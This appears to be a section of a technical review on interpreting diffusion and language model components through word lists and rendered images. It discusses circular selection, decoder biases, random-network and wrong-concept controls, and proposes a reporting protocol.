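Many of the listed tokens were explicit words for nudity, and some others were related terms. The researchers take this as confirmation that the components encode the concept.

But Δĉ is a piece of Δc, and Δc already contains the concept, because it is the difference between a prompt that mentions nudity and one that doesn't. A piece made in this way can never point away from the whole. Its cosine similarity with Δc is exactly the ratio of their lengths:

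cos(Δĉ, Δc) = |Δĉ| / |Δc|

A reconstruction can resemble Δc more closely than chance would predict even if its components are meaningless. In a text space of 1,024 dimensions, 64 random directions at right angles to each other capture 64/1,024 of the squared length of Δc on average, so a reconstruction from all of them has a cosine of about √0.0625 = 0.25 with Δc. The largest tenth of the coefficients hold 44% of that captured squared length, so a reconstruction from those alone has a cosine of about √(0.44 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.17. This is more than five times the standard deviation of the cosine between two unrelated vectors in this space, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1,024 ≈ 0.03.

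However, the check is only partly circular. No single token matches Δc perfectly, and one with a cosine of 0.5 to Δc would have an expected cosine of about 0.08 to the random reconstruction. In so large a vocabulary, some unrelated tokens would reach that by chance. The published list is clean enough to suggest that the two heads capture more of the difference than random directions would. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the same Δc, but with random directions or the components selected for Van Gogh, could show how much more.

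### A generator with most of its text input missing

Setting all the other components to zero puts the generator in a state that never occurred in training. Generating an image from only the top 10% of components sets 11,232 of the 12,480 to zero. Bae and colleagues warn that removing more than 30% of the components can degrade the overall quality of the images, and isolating the top 30% or less removes at least 70%.

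Zero isn't a neutral value for a component's output because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect the normal output to be centred there. For instance, every prompt begins and ends with the same special tokens, and the later layers normally receive whatever the heads write for those tokens. The isolated runs remove most of that input too. Some of the texture in the Van Gogh picture could therefore be what the generator produces whenever its input is damaged in this way. A picture made with every component at zero, and pictures made from random selections of the same size, would show how much of the texture comes from that damage.

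A researcher could also avoid the damage by replacing a component's output with its average over other inputs or with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends both methods because they keep a model closer to its usual activations. For example, one could run the generator on "a mountain" and replace only the selected components' outputs with their values from "a mountain in Van Gogh style". If those components are sufficient for the style, the image should show a mountain painted like Van Gogh's. This would be a much clearer result than a texture without a scene, because the model would be running on nearly normal input and the prediction would be specific.

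### What removal adds

The removal experiments are better evidence than the isolated pictures. They leave most of the generator's text input in place, and they use prompts that played no part in the selection. Bae and colleagues removed the top 20% of the components for nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the result on prompts that other researchers had collected or designed to make generators produce nudity. An automatic detector then checked the images. The table gives the percentage of detections on four of the benchmarks, where lower is better:

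| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell (K16) | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 25.03 | 97.89 | 68.10 | 69.76 |
| Bae and colleagues | 4.24 | 41.05 | 17.60 | 18.54 |
| SLD-Strong (guides generation) | 2.33 | 18.95 | 7.70 | 11.71 |
| SAFREE (guides generation) | 6.26 | 65.26 | 29.90 | 38.54 |
| RECE (edits weights by formula) | 4.24 | 10.53 | 25.00 | 21.46 |
| UCE (edits weights by formula) | 8.06 | 22.11 | 41.00 | 38.05 |
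| ESD (retrains) | 13.04 | 76.84 | 24.80 | 50.24 |
| MACE (retrains) | 25.56 | 89.47 | 66.00 | 68.29 |

The reductions are large, and simply removing the components did better than most of the purpose-built methods. This is good evidence that the selected components matter for producing this concept, even when prompts are worded differently from those used for selection.

The ranking of methods is less reliable. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, tested several of the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also with prompts from Ring-A-Bell. MACE reduced detections from 73.1% to 9.6%, while UCE reduced them only to 42.7%. Bae and colleagues found the opposite order, with UCE far ahead of MACE. A method's rank evidently depends a lot on the set-up, so performance "comparable to existing methods" is weak evidence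 that the components have been correctly identified.

Removal could also work by damaging the generator, since a model that can't draw people at all would pass the test. The researchers checked this with 1,000 ordinary captions and found that the images still matched their captions competitively. For image quality, the project page lists an FID of 40.67, which measures the distance between the statistics of two sets of images (lower is better). The ten edited models range from 26.02 to 41.34, and only two score worse than this one. The page lists no FID for the unedited model. The edited model can clearly still generate images, but the edit may considerably affect images unrelated to nudity.

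The isolated pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the benchmarks used version 1.4. More importantly, the benchmarks cover only nudity. For Van Gogh and neon, the only evidence that the selected components are necessary is example pictures.

### The detections that remain

After the removal, about 17% of the original detections remain on I2P and about 42% on the hardest set, Ring-A-Bell K16. Detector errors may explain some of these, but they could hardly explain the full 42%. Either components outside the selection must still be carrying the concept into the image, or other layers must be completing it from weak hints. Bae and colleagues attribute the differences between benchmarks to how sophisticated the prompts are. That seems right, and it means the selected subspace isn't the only place where the model encodes the concept. Prompts designed to get around a filter may use words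 whose vectors lie along other reading directions.

Moon and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They built two subspaces from six short prompts for a concept, one from the text vectors and one from the cross-attention outputs during generation. They trained a simple classifier on each subspace and tested it on new, more varied prompts that expressed the same concept. The classifier based on cross-attention outputs recognised about five times as many of these prompts as the one based on text vectors, on average across artistic styles, fictional characters and celebrities.

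This comparison measures what a classifier can decode, and Moon and colleagues took their text subspace directly from the prompts' vectors instead of from W_OV. It therefore applies only indirectly to the work of Bae and colleagues, who also chose their components from text alone. But the removal results support the same conclusion. For three artistic styles, an edit based on text vectors (CURE) lowered detections of the style from 65.5% to 42.7%, while a similar edit based on cross-attention outputs lowered them to 20.7%. A selection that takes the developing image into account apparently covers more of the ways a style can enter it.

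The same experiments show why a researcher also has to measure an edit's effect on other concepts. UCE reduced detections of the target style from 65.5% to 37.2%. When Moon and colleagues prompted the edited models for other artistic styles, detections of those styles fell further, from 63.6% to 14.0%, although the edit was meant to remove only the target style. Bae and colleagues report no comparable measurement for their Van Gogh components.

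### Which controls would settle the matter

Bae and colleagues report no random control or wrong-concept control in their paper or on their project page. Similar studies show that such controls are practical. Gentile and colleagues removed singular components from CLIP so that it would classify birds without relying on the background. A language model chose the components from their word lists, so the experiment tested the renders. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random components instead lowered it to 45.1%, averaged over five runs.

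Park and colleagues gave each of Stable Diffusion's 128 cross-attention heads a relevance score for each of 34 visual concepts, then weakened the heads one after another while generating images. In one example, the look of copper disappeared after they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had weakened 71. They also compared how quickly images stopped matching a concept under the two orders. The average gap over six concepts was 10.12, compared with 0.62 for a control that used random orders.

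The scores of individual random orders varied widely, though. For materials, one scored 5.85, close to the real ranking's 6.63, while another scored −1.94. One random selection would therefore be a poor control for the Van Gogh components.

Comparing the selected components with many random selections would still be too weak a test, because the selected components would win even if they were not meaningful. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept about 2,552 times as much as removing a random direction typically did. The paper does not treat this ratio as the size of an effect, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space overlaps with almost nothing, whatever the concept direction means. Similarly, a random fifth of the components would hold about 20% of the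 squared difference between two prompts, whereas the fifth with the largest differences would hold about 65% even if the directions were random.

A wrong-concept control is more demanding. A researcher would apply the same selection rule to a different contrast, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in neon light", and remove the same number of components. If removing these components also removes Van Gogh's style, the original selection isn't specific to Van Gogh. An unrelated phrase of similar length, such as "in a wooden frame", would show how much of the effect comes from adding any words. Monet would be the hardest comparison, since the original selection could have found components for impressionist painting, or for paintings in general.

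As a further control, researchers could test whether singular vectors are the right units by replacing each head's 64 reading directions with a random rotation of them, rotating the rest of the decomposition to match, and repeating the selection. This would leave the head's overall computation unchanged. If components from the rotated version isolate and remove the style just as well, the result depends on the selection rule and is not evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

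*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives some reason to expect singular vectors to do better. In a small trained model whose features could be observed directly, the head's singular vectors lined up with the features it used. The paper also proves that this happens under certain conditions. But these results concern the matrix that determines where a head attends, not W_OV. Singular vectors can also be partly arbitrary. When two components have the same σ, rotating their directions together gives an equally valid decomposition, and when the values are merely close, small changes in the weights can mix the directions.

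The most informative experiment on the Van Gogh claim would combine these controls with the patching test described above. The researcher would patch the Van Gogh, Monet, neon and rotated selections into runs on many new scenes. People or a classifier would then name the style of each image without being told which selection produced it. Removing the Van Gogh components from runs on the same scenes would show whether his style disappears while Monet's remains.

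## CLIP attention heads drawn by a diffusion decoder

The Van Gogh pictures came from an image generator, which was used to turn its own components into images. CLIP's image encoder only turns images into vectors, so drawing a part of CLIP requires a separate diffusion model that can turn CLIP vectors into images. That model has learned what images usually look like, so some of what appears in its pictures may come from its own training instead of from CLIP.

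### A decoder that always draws something

A text-to-image model produces an image for any prompt, even one made of words it has not learned. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) analysed more than 750,000 images from the commercial generator Midjourney and found "default images", which look much alike although their prompts are unrelated.

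Brain research shows how misleading this can be. Several groups have used diffusion models to reconstruct what a person in a scanner is looking at. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tried two of these methods on scans of people looking at simple geometric shapes, and got realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes. When they shuffled the scan data so that it held no information about what the person had seen, one method still gave convincing pictures if they generated five and kept the best. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of such methods, as the brain signal weakens, the output collapses towards the decoder's typical image for a category but looks no less realistic.

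Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio. Applied to a component, it is

Λ = P(convincing picture | component encodes the concept) / P(convincing picture | it doesn't)

In their example, a brain reconstruction looks realistic with probability 0.95 if it reflects the brain data and 0.90 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that the reconstruction reflects the data. Suppose instead that the test is whether the picture identifies the right photograph among 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction passes with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, the ratio is 90. A better image generator doesn't raise the ratio for realism, because it makes spurious pictures look realistic too.

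### Diffusion Lens on text encoders

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, adapted the logit lens to the text encoders of text-to-image models. They take the vectors from an intermediate layer ℓ of the encoder, apply its final normalisation, and pass them to the diffusion model that draws the image:

image = Diffusion(LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, whose text encoder is a language model called T5. They drew images from every fourth layer, with four random starting points per prompt. People and GPT-4V then answered about 66,560 questions about the images, such as whether a particular object appeared. The main findings for Deep Floyd, whose last layer is layer 24, were:

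- Single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24.
- Early layers often gave the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on a cloud.
- Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8. Rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared mostly in the top layers.

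These findings cover only prompts for which every image from the last layer was correct. Toker and colleagues also found that, for simple prompts, about 80% of the failures had a correct image at some earlier layer, so the encoder seems to have represented the right content and then lost it.

Toker and colleagues point out that the final normalisation, unlike a fitted map, adds no information. But the diffusion model that follows can add a great deal. If a layer encodes only "small hoofed animal", the generator may well draw a more common species because its training data included more pictures of that species. The dik-dik could therefore appear late partly because the generator needs a more exact vector to draw one.

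The same doubt applies to a prompt for "a black bird and a green bear", which produced a black bear at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the common phrase "black bear" biases the model, but the pictures alone can't show whether the bias is in the text encoder or the diffusion model.

### Drawing one attention head

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, applied this approach to CLIP ViT-bigG/14, an image encoder with 48 layers of 16 attention heads each. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 is built to generate images from this encoder's output. They used eight photographs from ImageNet.

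Diffusion Lens worked fairly well on the residual stream, where the pictures began to resemble the input photograph at around layer 30. It worked badly on single heads. A few heads in the last layers gave meaningful pictures, such as one that looked something like a snake, but many others gave pictures that resembled each other rather than the input. One would expect this if a single head's output contains too little information to guide the generator, which then produces a default image.

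Their alternative, Diffusion Steering Lens, makes one head's contribution much larger:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and record the head's output, x.
2. Run it on an image of random noise and record the head's output there, x*, along with the outputs of all later heads and MLP blocks.
3. In the noise run, replace the head's output with x* + α(x − x*), where α = 100.
4. Hold all later heads and MLP blocks at their recorded noise values, and let Kandinsky draw the encoder's final vector.

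The size of α matters because one head out of 768 contributes little. Suppose the rest of the final vector has length 50 and the head's output differs between the two runs by a vector of length 1. Without the push, the difference is 2% as long as the rest, but with α = 100 it is twice as long, so it largely determines what Kandinsky draws. Takatsuki and colleagues found that low values of α gave noisy pictures and values above 10 gave stable ones.

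Step 4 isolates the head's direct effect, so the method is a visual counterpart of direct logit attribution and also misses effects that pass through later layers. In the toy model, it would draw a cat for component A and nothing for component B, because it stops the later layer from responding to either.

### Removing the heads to check their pictures

Takatsuki and colleagues then removed each head's output and measured how much the direction of the encoder's final vector changed. Heads whose pictures were more similar to the input photograph tended to have larger effects. The relation was weaker for pictures made with the plain Diffusion Lens. The results are shown in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how strong the relation is.

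Some heads gave pictures very similar to the input but mattered little when removed. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that other parts of the encoder compensate for the loss. There are at least two other possible explanations:

- Every head gets the same hundredfold push, so a head that normally contributes very little can still give a clear picture.
- The measure of damage is cosine similarity, which ignores length. If the final vector is (3, 0) and a head supplies (1, 0) of it, removing the head leaves (2, 0). The direction is the same, so the measured effect is zero, although the head supplied a third of the vector.

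The experiment also uses CLIP's own vector space to measure both the pictures and the damage. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn against such overlaps. In one brain study, images built from decoded CLIP features were matched to the right target about 75% of the time when compared in CLIP's space, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was close to chance on a pixel-based measure.

A further experiment tests the content of the pictures as well as their similarity to the input. Takatsuki and colleagues added an object, such as a flower, a clock or a car, to each photograph. They drew every head's contribution and used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether the object was clearly the main subject of each picture. Working back from the last layer, they removed the heads whose pictures passed this check. If the pictures correctly show what the heads encode, removing these heads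 should move the encoder's output towards its output for the original photograph.

Removing the chosen heads had this effect for every object the researchers tried, and consistently more than removing random heads did. They drew the random heads 50 times, each time taking the same number from each layer and only from heads that had got a "no". The chosen heads did nearly as well as heads selected directly by their measured effect, which the researchers treat as the best possible result.

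This is much better evidence than the scatter plot. The pictures predicted a specific change, and the random selections show that removing arbitrary heads from those layers would not have produced it. But the heads that got a "no" probably include many with vague pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate heads that show a flower from heads that show anything clearly. Researchers could also remove the heads that clearly show the original subject, which should move the output away from the original photograph.

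The results also come from only eight photographs and one encoder, and the added objects are easy to draw. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the push may change the content being drawn and that the diffusion model can introduce artefacts. They use random selections to test the effect of removing heads, but they publish no pictures of random vectors with the same push, which would show what Kandinsky draws when a vector encodes nothing in particular.

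### Crediting only what stays constant

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so it can draw many different pictures from the same vector. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) use this to separate the vector's contribution from the decoder's. They train a diffusion model, RCDM, to draw photographs from an encoder's vectors, then draw several samples from one vector. They count only what stays the same across the samples as encoded in the vector. If every sample shows a dog facing left but the backgrounds differ, the vector encodes the dog and its pose but not the background.

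Bordes and colleagues applied this rule to encoders that learn from unlabelled photographs. These encoders are trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of one photograph, such as colour and greyscale copies. Researchers usually train them with a small extra network on top, called the projector, which they later discard. Samples drawn from the encoder's own vectors matched even in an animal's pose and size, while those drawn from the projector's output varied much more. The encoder had therefore kept information that its training was supposed to remove. Simple classifiers were also about ten percentage points more accurate on the encoder's vectors than on the projector's output, which supports this reading.

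The rule fails if the decoder has habits of its own. Suppose that a vector encodes "dog" and nothing about the background, but that the decoder puts 90% of its dogs on grass. Nine out of ten samples will then show grass, and the rule will credit the vector with it. To measure the habit, a researcher can give the same decoder vectors from photographs of dogs on snow or on a sofa. The useful quantity is a difference:

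share of samples with grass (dog on grass) − share of samples with grass (dog elsewhere)

If the shares are 95% and 90%, almost all of the grass comes from the decoder.

Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph and checked whether the samples changed with it. The samples followed changes in scale and colour but not a vertical shift. A decoder's fixed tendencies can't explain samples that change with the input, so such changes are better evidence than constancy alone. They also drew samples from an untrained network. Anything that can be recovered from an untrained network can't be evidence of what the encoder learned in training.

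The other half of the rule, that whatever varies is missing from the vector, can also fail. An RCDM trained on ordinary photographs had difficulty reproducing street scenes drawn as flat areas of colour. Bordes and colleagues trained another RCDM on such images, leaving the encoder unchanged, and it reproduced them very faithfully. The vectors therefore already contained the information that the original decoder couldn't draw.

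### Putting the picture back through the encoder

One can also check a generated image by encoding it again and comparing the result with the vector it came from. Bordes and colleagues did this by ranking 50,000 photographs on their closeness to each re-encoded image. The photograph that had supplied the vector was nearly always the closest for encoders trained without labels, but its average rank was 5.65 for one trained with labels.

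A good rank can hide a large distance. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, tested RCDM on 200 photographs and an encoder trained with labels. They compared it with their own decoder, which re-encodes the unfinished picture at each step and steers it towards the target vector:

| Image | Mean squared distance from the target vector |
|---|---|
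| RCDM | 277 |
| Most similar real photograph in the dataset | 71 |
| Shirahama and colleagues' decoder | 8.6 |

By this measure, an RCDM picture matched the vector less closely than a different photograph would have. Half of the 200 photographs came from a dataset that RCDM was not trained on, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The closer match takes about two and a half hours per image to produce.

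A picture can closely match the vector it was decoded from without being meaningful. When Shirahama and colleagues gave their decoder CLIP's vectors for captions, the pictures looked nothing like the photographs that the captions described. But the pictures' cosine similarity to the caption vectors averaged 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the real photographs. They conclude that no real images lie near those vectors. A head's output multiplied by 100 could also lie far from any real image, in which case a picture of it would be weak evidence of what the head contributes to a normal image.

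### SAE features on the same decoder

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, used the same encoder and generator to draw SAE features. He trained an SAE on CLIP's final vectors for 1.4 million images, which gave about 58,000 features active on at least one image. To draw a feature, he added it to the vector of a standard template image at 7.5 times its highest normal activation, then drew the result with Kandinsky. Because the SAE works on the encoder's output, this method doesn't skip any later CLIP layers.

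The template is a useful control because it shows what Kandinsky draws without the feature. A background that appears in both pictures can't be attributed to the feature. A human rater judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 pictures clearly displayed the feature. This is encouraging, although recognising a feature whose meaning is already known is easier than naming it from the picture alone.

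Some features left the template almost unchanged, including those for text and fine compression artefacts. These features respond to something in real images, but Kandinsky may be unable to draw it or may ignore that part of the vector.

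## Selection and chance in the choice of examples

A human rater judged 88% of a random sample of Kandinsky's SAE pictures to be clear. Many papers instead print a few examples the researchers chose, so a reader can't tell how many others made no sense. If someone decodes hundreds of components, a few of the results may look coherent by chance, and those are the most likely to end up in a figure.

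### One neuron with three themes

A common way to name a component is to look for a theme in the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a Google language model. BERT's last layer gives a vector of 768 numbers for a sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron.

In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most ask what songs such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they begin with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they describe people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names are unrelated.

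To find out how typical this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences, looking for a property that at least three of the sentences shared. The ten were the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

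| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators weren't just imagining the patterns, since they rarely agreed on one in random sentences. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

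Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, which tend to share a topic. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so their furthest sentences come from different neighbourhoods. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Europe are probably all in Norway and the ten northernmost in Africa are probably all in Tunisia, although "north" doesn't mean "Norwegian" or "Tunisian".

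Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators, who differed in how readily they saw patterns. Their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Some neurons have a stable meaning. The researchers checked pairs of neurons and common words, and in 1.9% of the pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce almost no such pairs. A neuron's top ten sentences are a poor way to find these meanings because they show only its strongest activations in one dataset. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

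### What a random direction decodes to

Word lists can also look meaningful by chance. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or 1/32 in the text space of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Measurements on language models agree with the formula. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared random directions with directions from the unembedding, using 200 random draws per model. The average absolute cosine was 0.011 to 0.015, as expected for vectors with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions.

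If a researcher had picked one token in advance, a cosine of 0.13 with a random direction would be remarkable, since luck would produce it only about once in 60,000 tries. But a decoder compares the direction with all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and reports the best matches. The largest of that many independent draws is on average about 4.2 standard deviations above zero:

expected best cosine ≈ 4.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.13

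The sixteenth-best token would have a cosine of about 0.11, so a meaningless direction normally gives a list of 16 tokens with cosines between 0.11 and 0.13.

Such a list can have a theme because related tokens have similar vectors. Suppose the best match is "sword", with a cosine of 0.13, and the vectors for "sword" and "blade" have a cosine of 0.6. The expected cosine for "blade" is then 0.6 × 0.13 ≈ 0.08, and its chance of reaching the top 16 is about one in eight, compared with about one in 3,000 for an unrelated token. If twenty tokens are as similar to "sword" as "blade" is, two or three of them will probably make the list, and it will look like a list about weapons.

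The scoring method also affects how coherent a random list looks. The logit lens uses dot products instead of cosines, which favours tokens with long vectors. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), these tokens tend to be less interpretable. Random directions may therefore decode to odd fragments with the logit lens and to ordinary words with cosines.

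### How many good examples to expect by luck

Suppose one random list in 20 looks coherent to a reader. A researcher who decodes one list for each of the 195 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 can then expect about ten coherent-looking lists even if every head is meaningless, and has about a 97% chance of getting at least five, which is enough for a figure. Decoding all 12,480 singular components would produce about 624 such lists.

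The rate of one in 20 is an assumption. The true rate depends on the decoder, the material and the reader, so a researcher has to measure it for each method. For BERT's top sentences, it was above 80%.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists the top three tokens for two "illustrative" concepts. The steering direction for surprise decodes to "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly". Three matching words are unlikely to be luck when the concept was fixed before decoding, but two examples can't show how often the method produces tokens that match the concept this well.

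*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) prints the top five tokens for each of seven emotion vectors, including the noise. The vector for "angry" gives only forms of "anger" and "rage", while the one for "inspired" gives "neglected", "excited", "inspired", "dusty" and "ideas". This is more useful than showing only clean examples, because readers can see that the method works better for some emotions than for others.

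### SAE features from untrained networks

Another control is to run the whole method on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They picked 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model described each feature based on the texts that activate it most, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the feature.

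At the largest model size, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those of features from the trained network, but they scored relatively worse at the smallest sizes.

A random network still gives each token its own fixed vector, so an SAE can find describable features for single tokens. One feature from a fully randomised network is active on the token "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The language model described the feature as representing nouns for people or entities with authority or possessions. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, the descriptions' scores fell to about the level of guessing.

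Heap and colleagues also found that the trained and random networks differ in how many different tokens their features are active on. In the trained model, features in later layers are active on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks mostly stay tied to one or a few. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The paper concludes that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something learned, but not that they find nothing in trained models.

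In earlier comparisons, by contrast, other researchers found that description scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The result for language may partly reflect how much one can predict from single words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their best-performing baseline, each feature's writing direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of 200 randomly chosen features were 88% accurate on average, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. Guessing would give 50%.

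This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because training can still change a direction a lot within the limit of 0.8. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions.

A stricter baseline keeps the reading directions fixed at random values and learns only the thresholds and writing directions. About 30% of its features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. For concepts such as a text's language or sentiment, Korznikov and colleagues also picked the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, and tested how well it detected the concept. Features with random reading directions reached 65% accuracy on average, compared with 70% for the ordinary SAE and 50%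 for guessing. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

### Singular vectors and random matrices

The word lists for singular vectors have had less thorough controls. In 2022, two researchers used the unembedding to decode the singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's weight matrices and found many lists with clear themes, such as politics or fire. Besides presenting their best examples, they labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices. They counted a list as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted a theme. The share of interpretable lists rose with depth.

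GPT-3 then labeled directions in three sizes of GPT-2. It classified about 40–50% of the lists as interpretable in early layers and 80–90% in late ones, but its answers depended heavily on the prompt. It produced themes for meaningless lists when the prompt included too many examples of lists with a theme, and classified every list as meaningless when too many of the examples were meaningless.

For comparison, the researchers decoded random matrices and saw no themes, but they judged this by eye rather than counting. In the study by Geva and colleagues, by contrast, annotators fitted 16% of tokens from random vectors to a pattern. Giving GPT-3 the real and random lists mixed together would have shown how many themes it reports in random lists.

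Researchers still use the approach. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes singular vectors of MLP weights as a training-free alternative to SAEs. *Small Singular Values Matter* offers a different kind of control by comparing a trained matrix's singular values with those that random matrix theory predicts for a matrix without any learned information. The trained matrices differ from the prediction among both the largest and the smallest values. A researcher could use such a test to choose which components to decode before seeing any words, but it can't show whether the words correctly describe what those components encode.

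### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. Its first example is a BERT model with random weights, in which several components of the activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these results. The harder cases are results that are much better than guessing but no better than the same method's results on a random network.

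The paper's remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test, with B = 100, to linear probes for three properties:

| Property and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
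|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Location of a place, Pythia-160M | Much better | The final layers are better |

The probes are a type of decoder, so the same test could apply to word lists or pictures, with a coherence score or a reader's success rate in place of the probe's accuracy.

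### Objections to random controls

A network with random layers still carries information about its input. The word "terrible" has its own vector before any layer acts on it, so a probe can learn to associate that vector with bad reviews, and random layers don't erase the difference between it and the vectors of other words. In the location experiment, the random networks had random layers but kept the trained token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and 38% was still recoverable after the last random layer.

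*The Dead Salmons* warns that a layer may contain a property even if decoding works no better on it than on a random network. The paper focuses on how much better the trained model does than random ones. This comparison is relevant to claims that the model learned to compute a concept, but not to whether the concept can be decoded.

The BERT result has a similar limit. A random direction whose top sentences are all about war does covary with war in that dataset. The patterns can still be real, but the 82% figure for random directions makes them useless as evidence that the model has a special direction for war.

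Controls also differ in what they test. Resetting one layer tests what that layer contributes, randomly rotating the activations tests whether particular directions matter, and shuffling the labels tests how well a decoder does when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

Single random draws also vary widely, as they did when Park and colleagues weakened attention heads in random orders. *GEMS* (2026) tested whether directions for moral viewpoints, such as utilitarianism, raise the probability of related words. These directions did so in about 77% of cases on average. Random directions averaged about 48%, with individual results ranging from 10% to 76%.

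### A protocol for reporting renders

These studies suggest a procedure that most researchers could follow:

1. Before looking at any renders, write down which components to decode, with which decoder and settings, and what would count as a success. If the method selects components for a concept, test them on new data to avoid the circularity in the Van Gogh case.
2. Publish a random sample of the renders, including the meaningless ones, next to any chosen examples. State how many components were decoded.
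3. Test whether readers can match renders to components without knowing which belongs to which. For example, give them ten word lists and ten descriptions of what changed when each component was removed. Random pairing gets one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time.
4. Mix in renders of many random components and of components selected for a different concept, such as Monet's style when the claim is about Van Gogh's.
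5. Correct for the number of components inspected.

The last step can require many random renders. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 195 heads, the threshold is about 0.00026, and the formula for p can't give a value that low with fewer than 3,899 random renders. That is too many for human readers to judge, so the scoring has to be automatic.

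When people judge the lists, comparing rates is more practical. Suppose they call 40 of 195 real lists coherent, and 10 of 195 random ones. About 10 of the 40, or a quarter, could then be coherent by chance. The estimate doesn't identify which ones, but readers of the report can use it to decide how far to trust a typical example.

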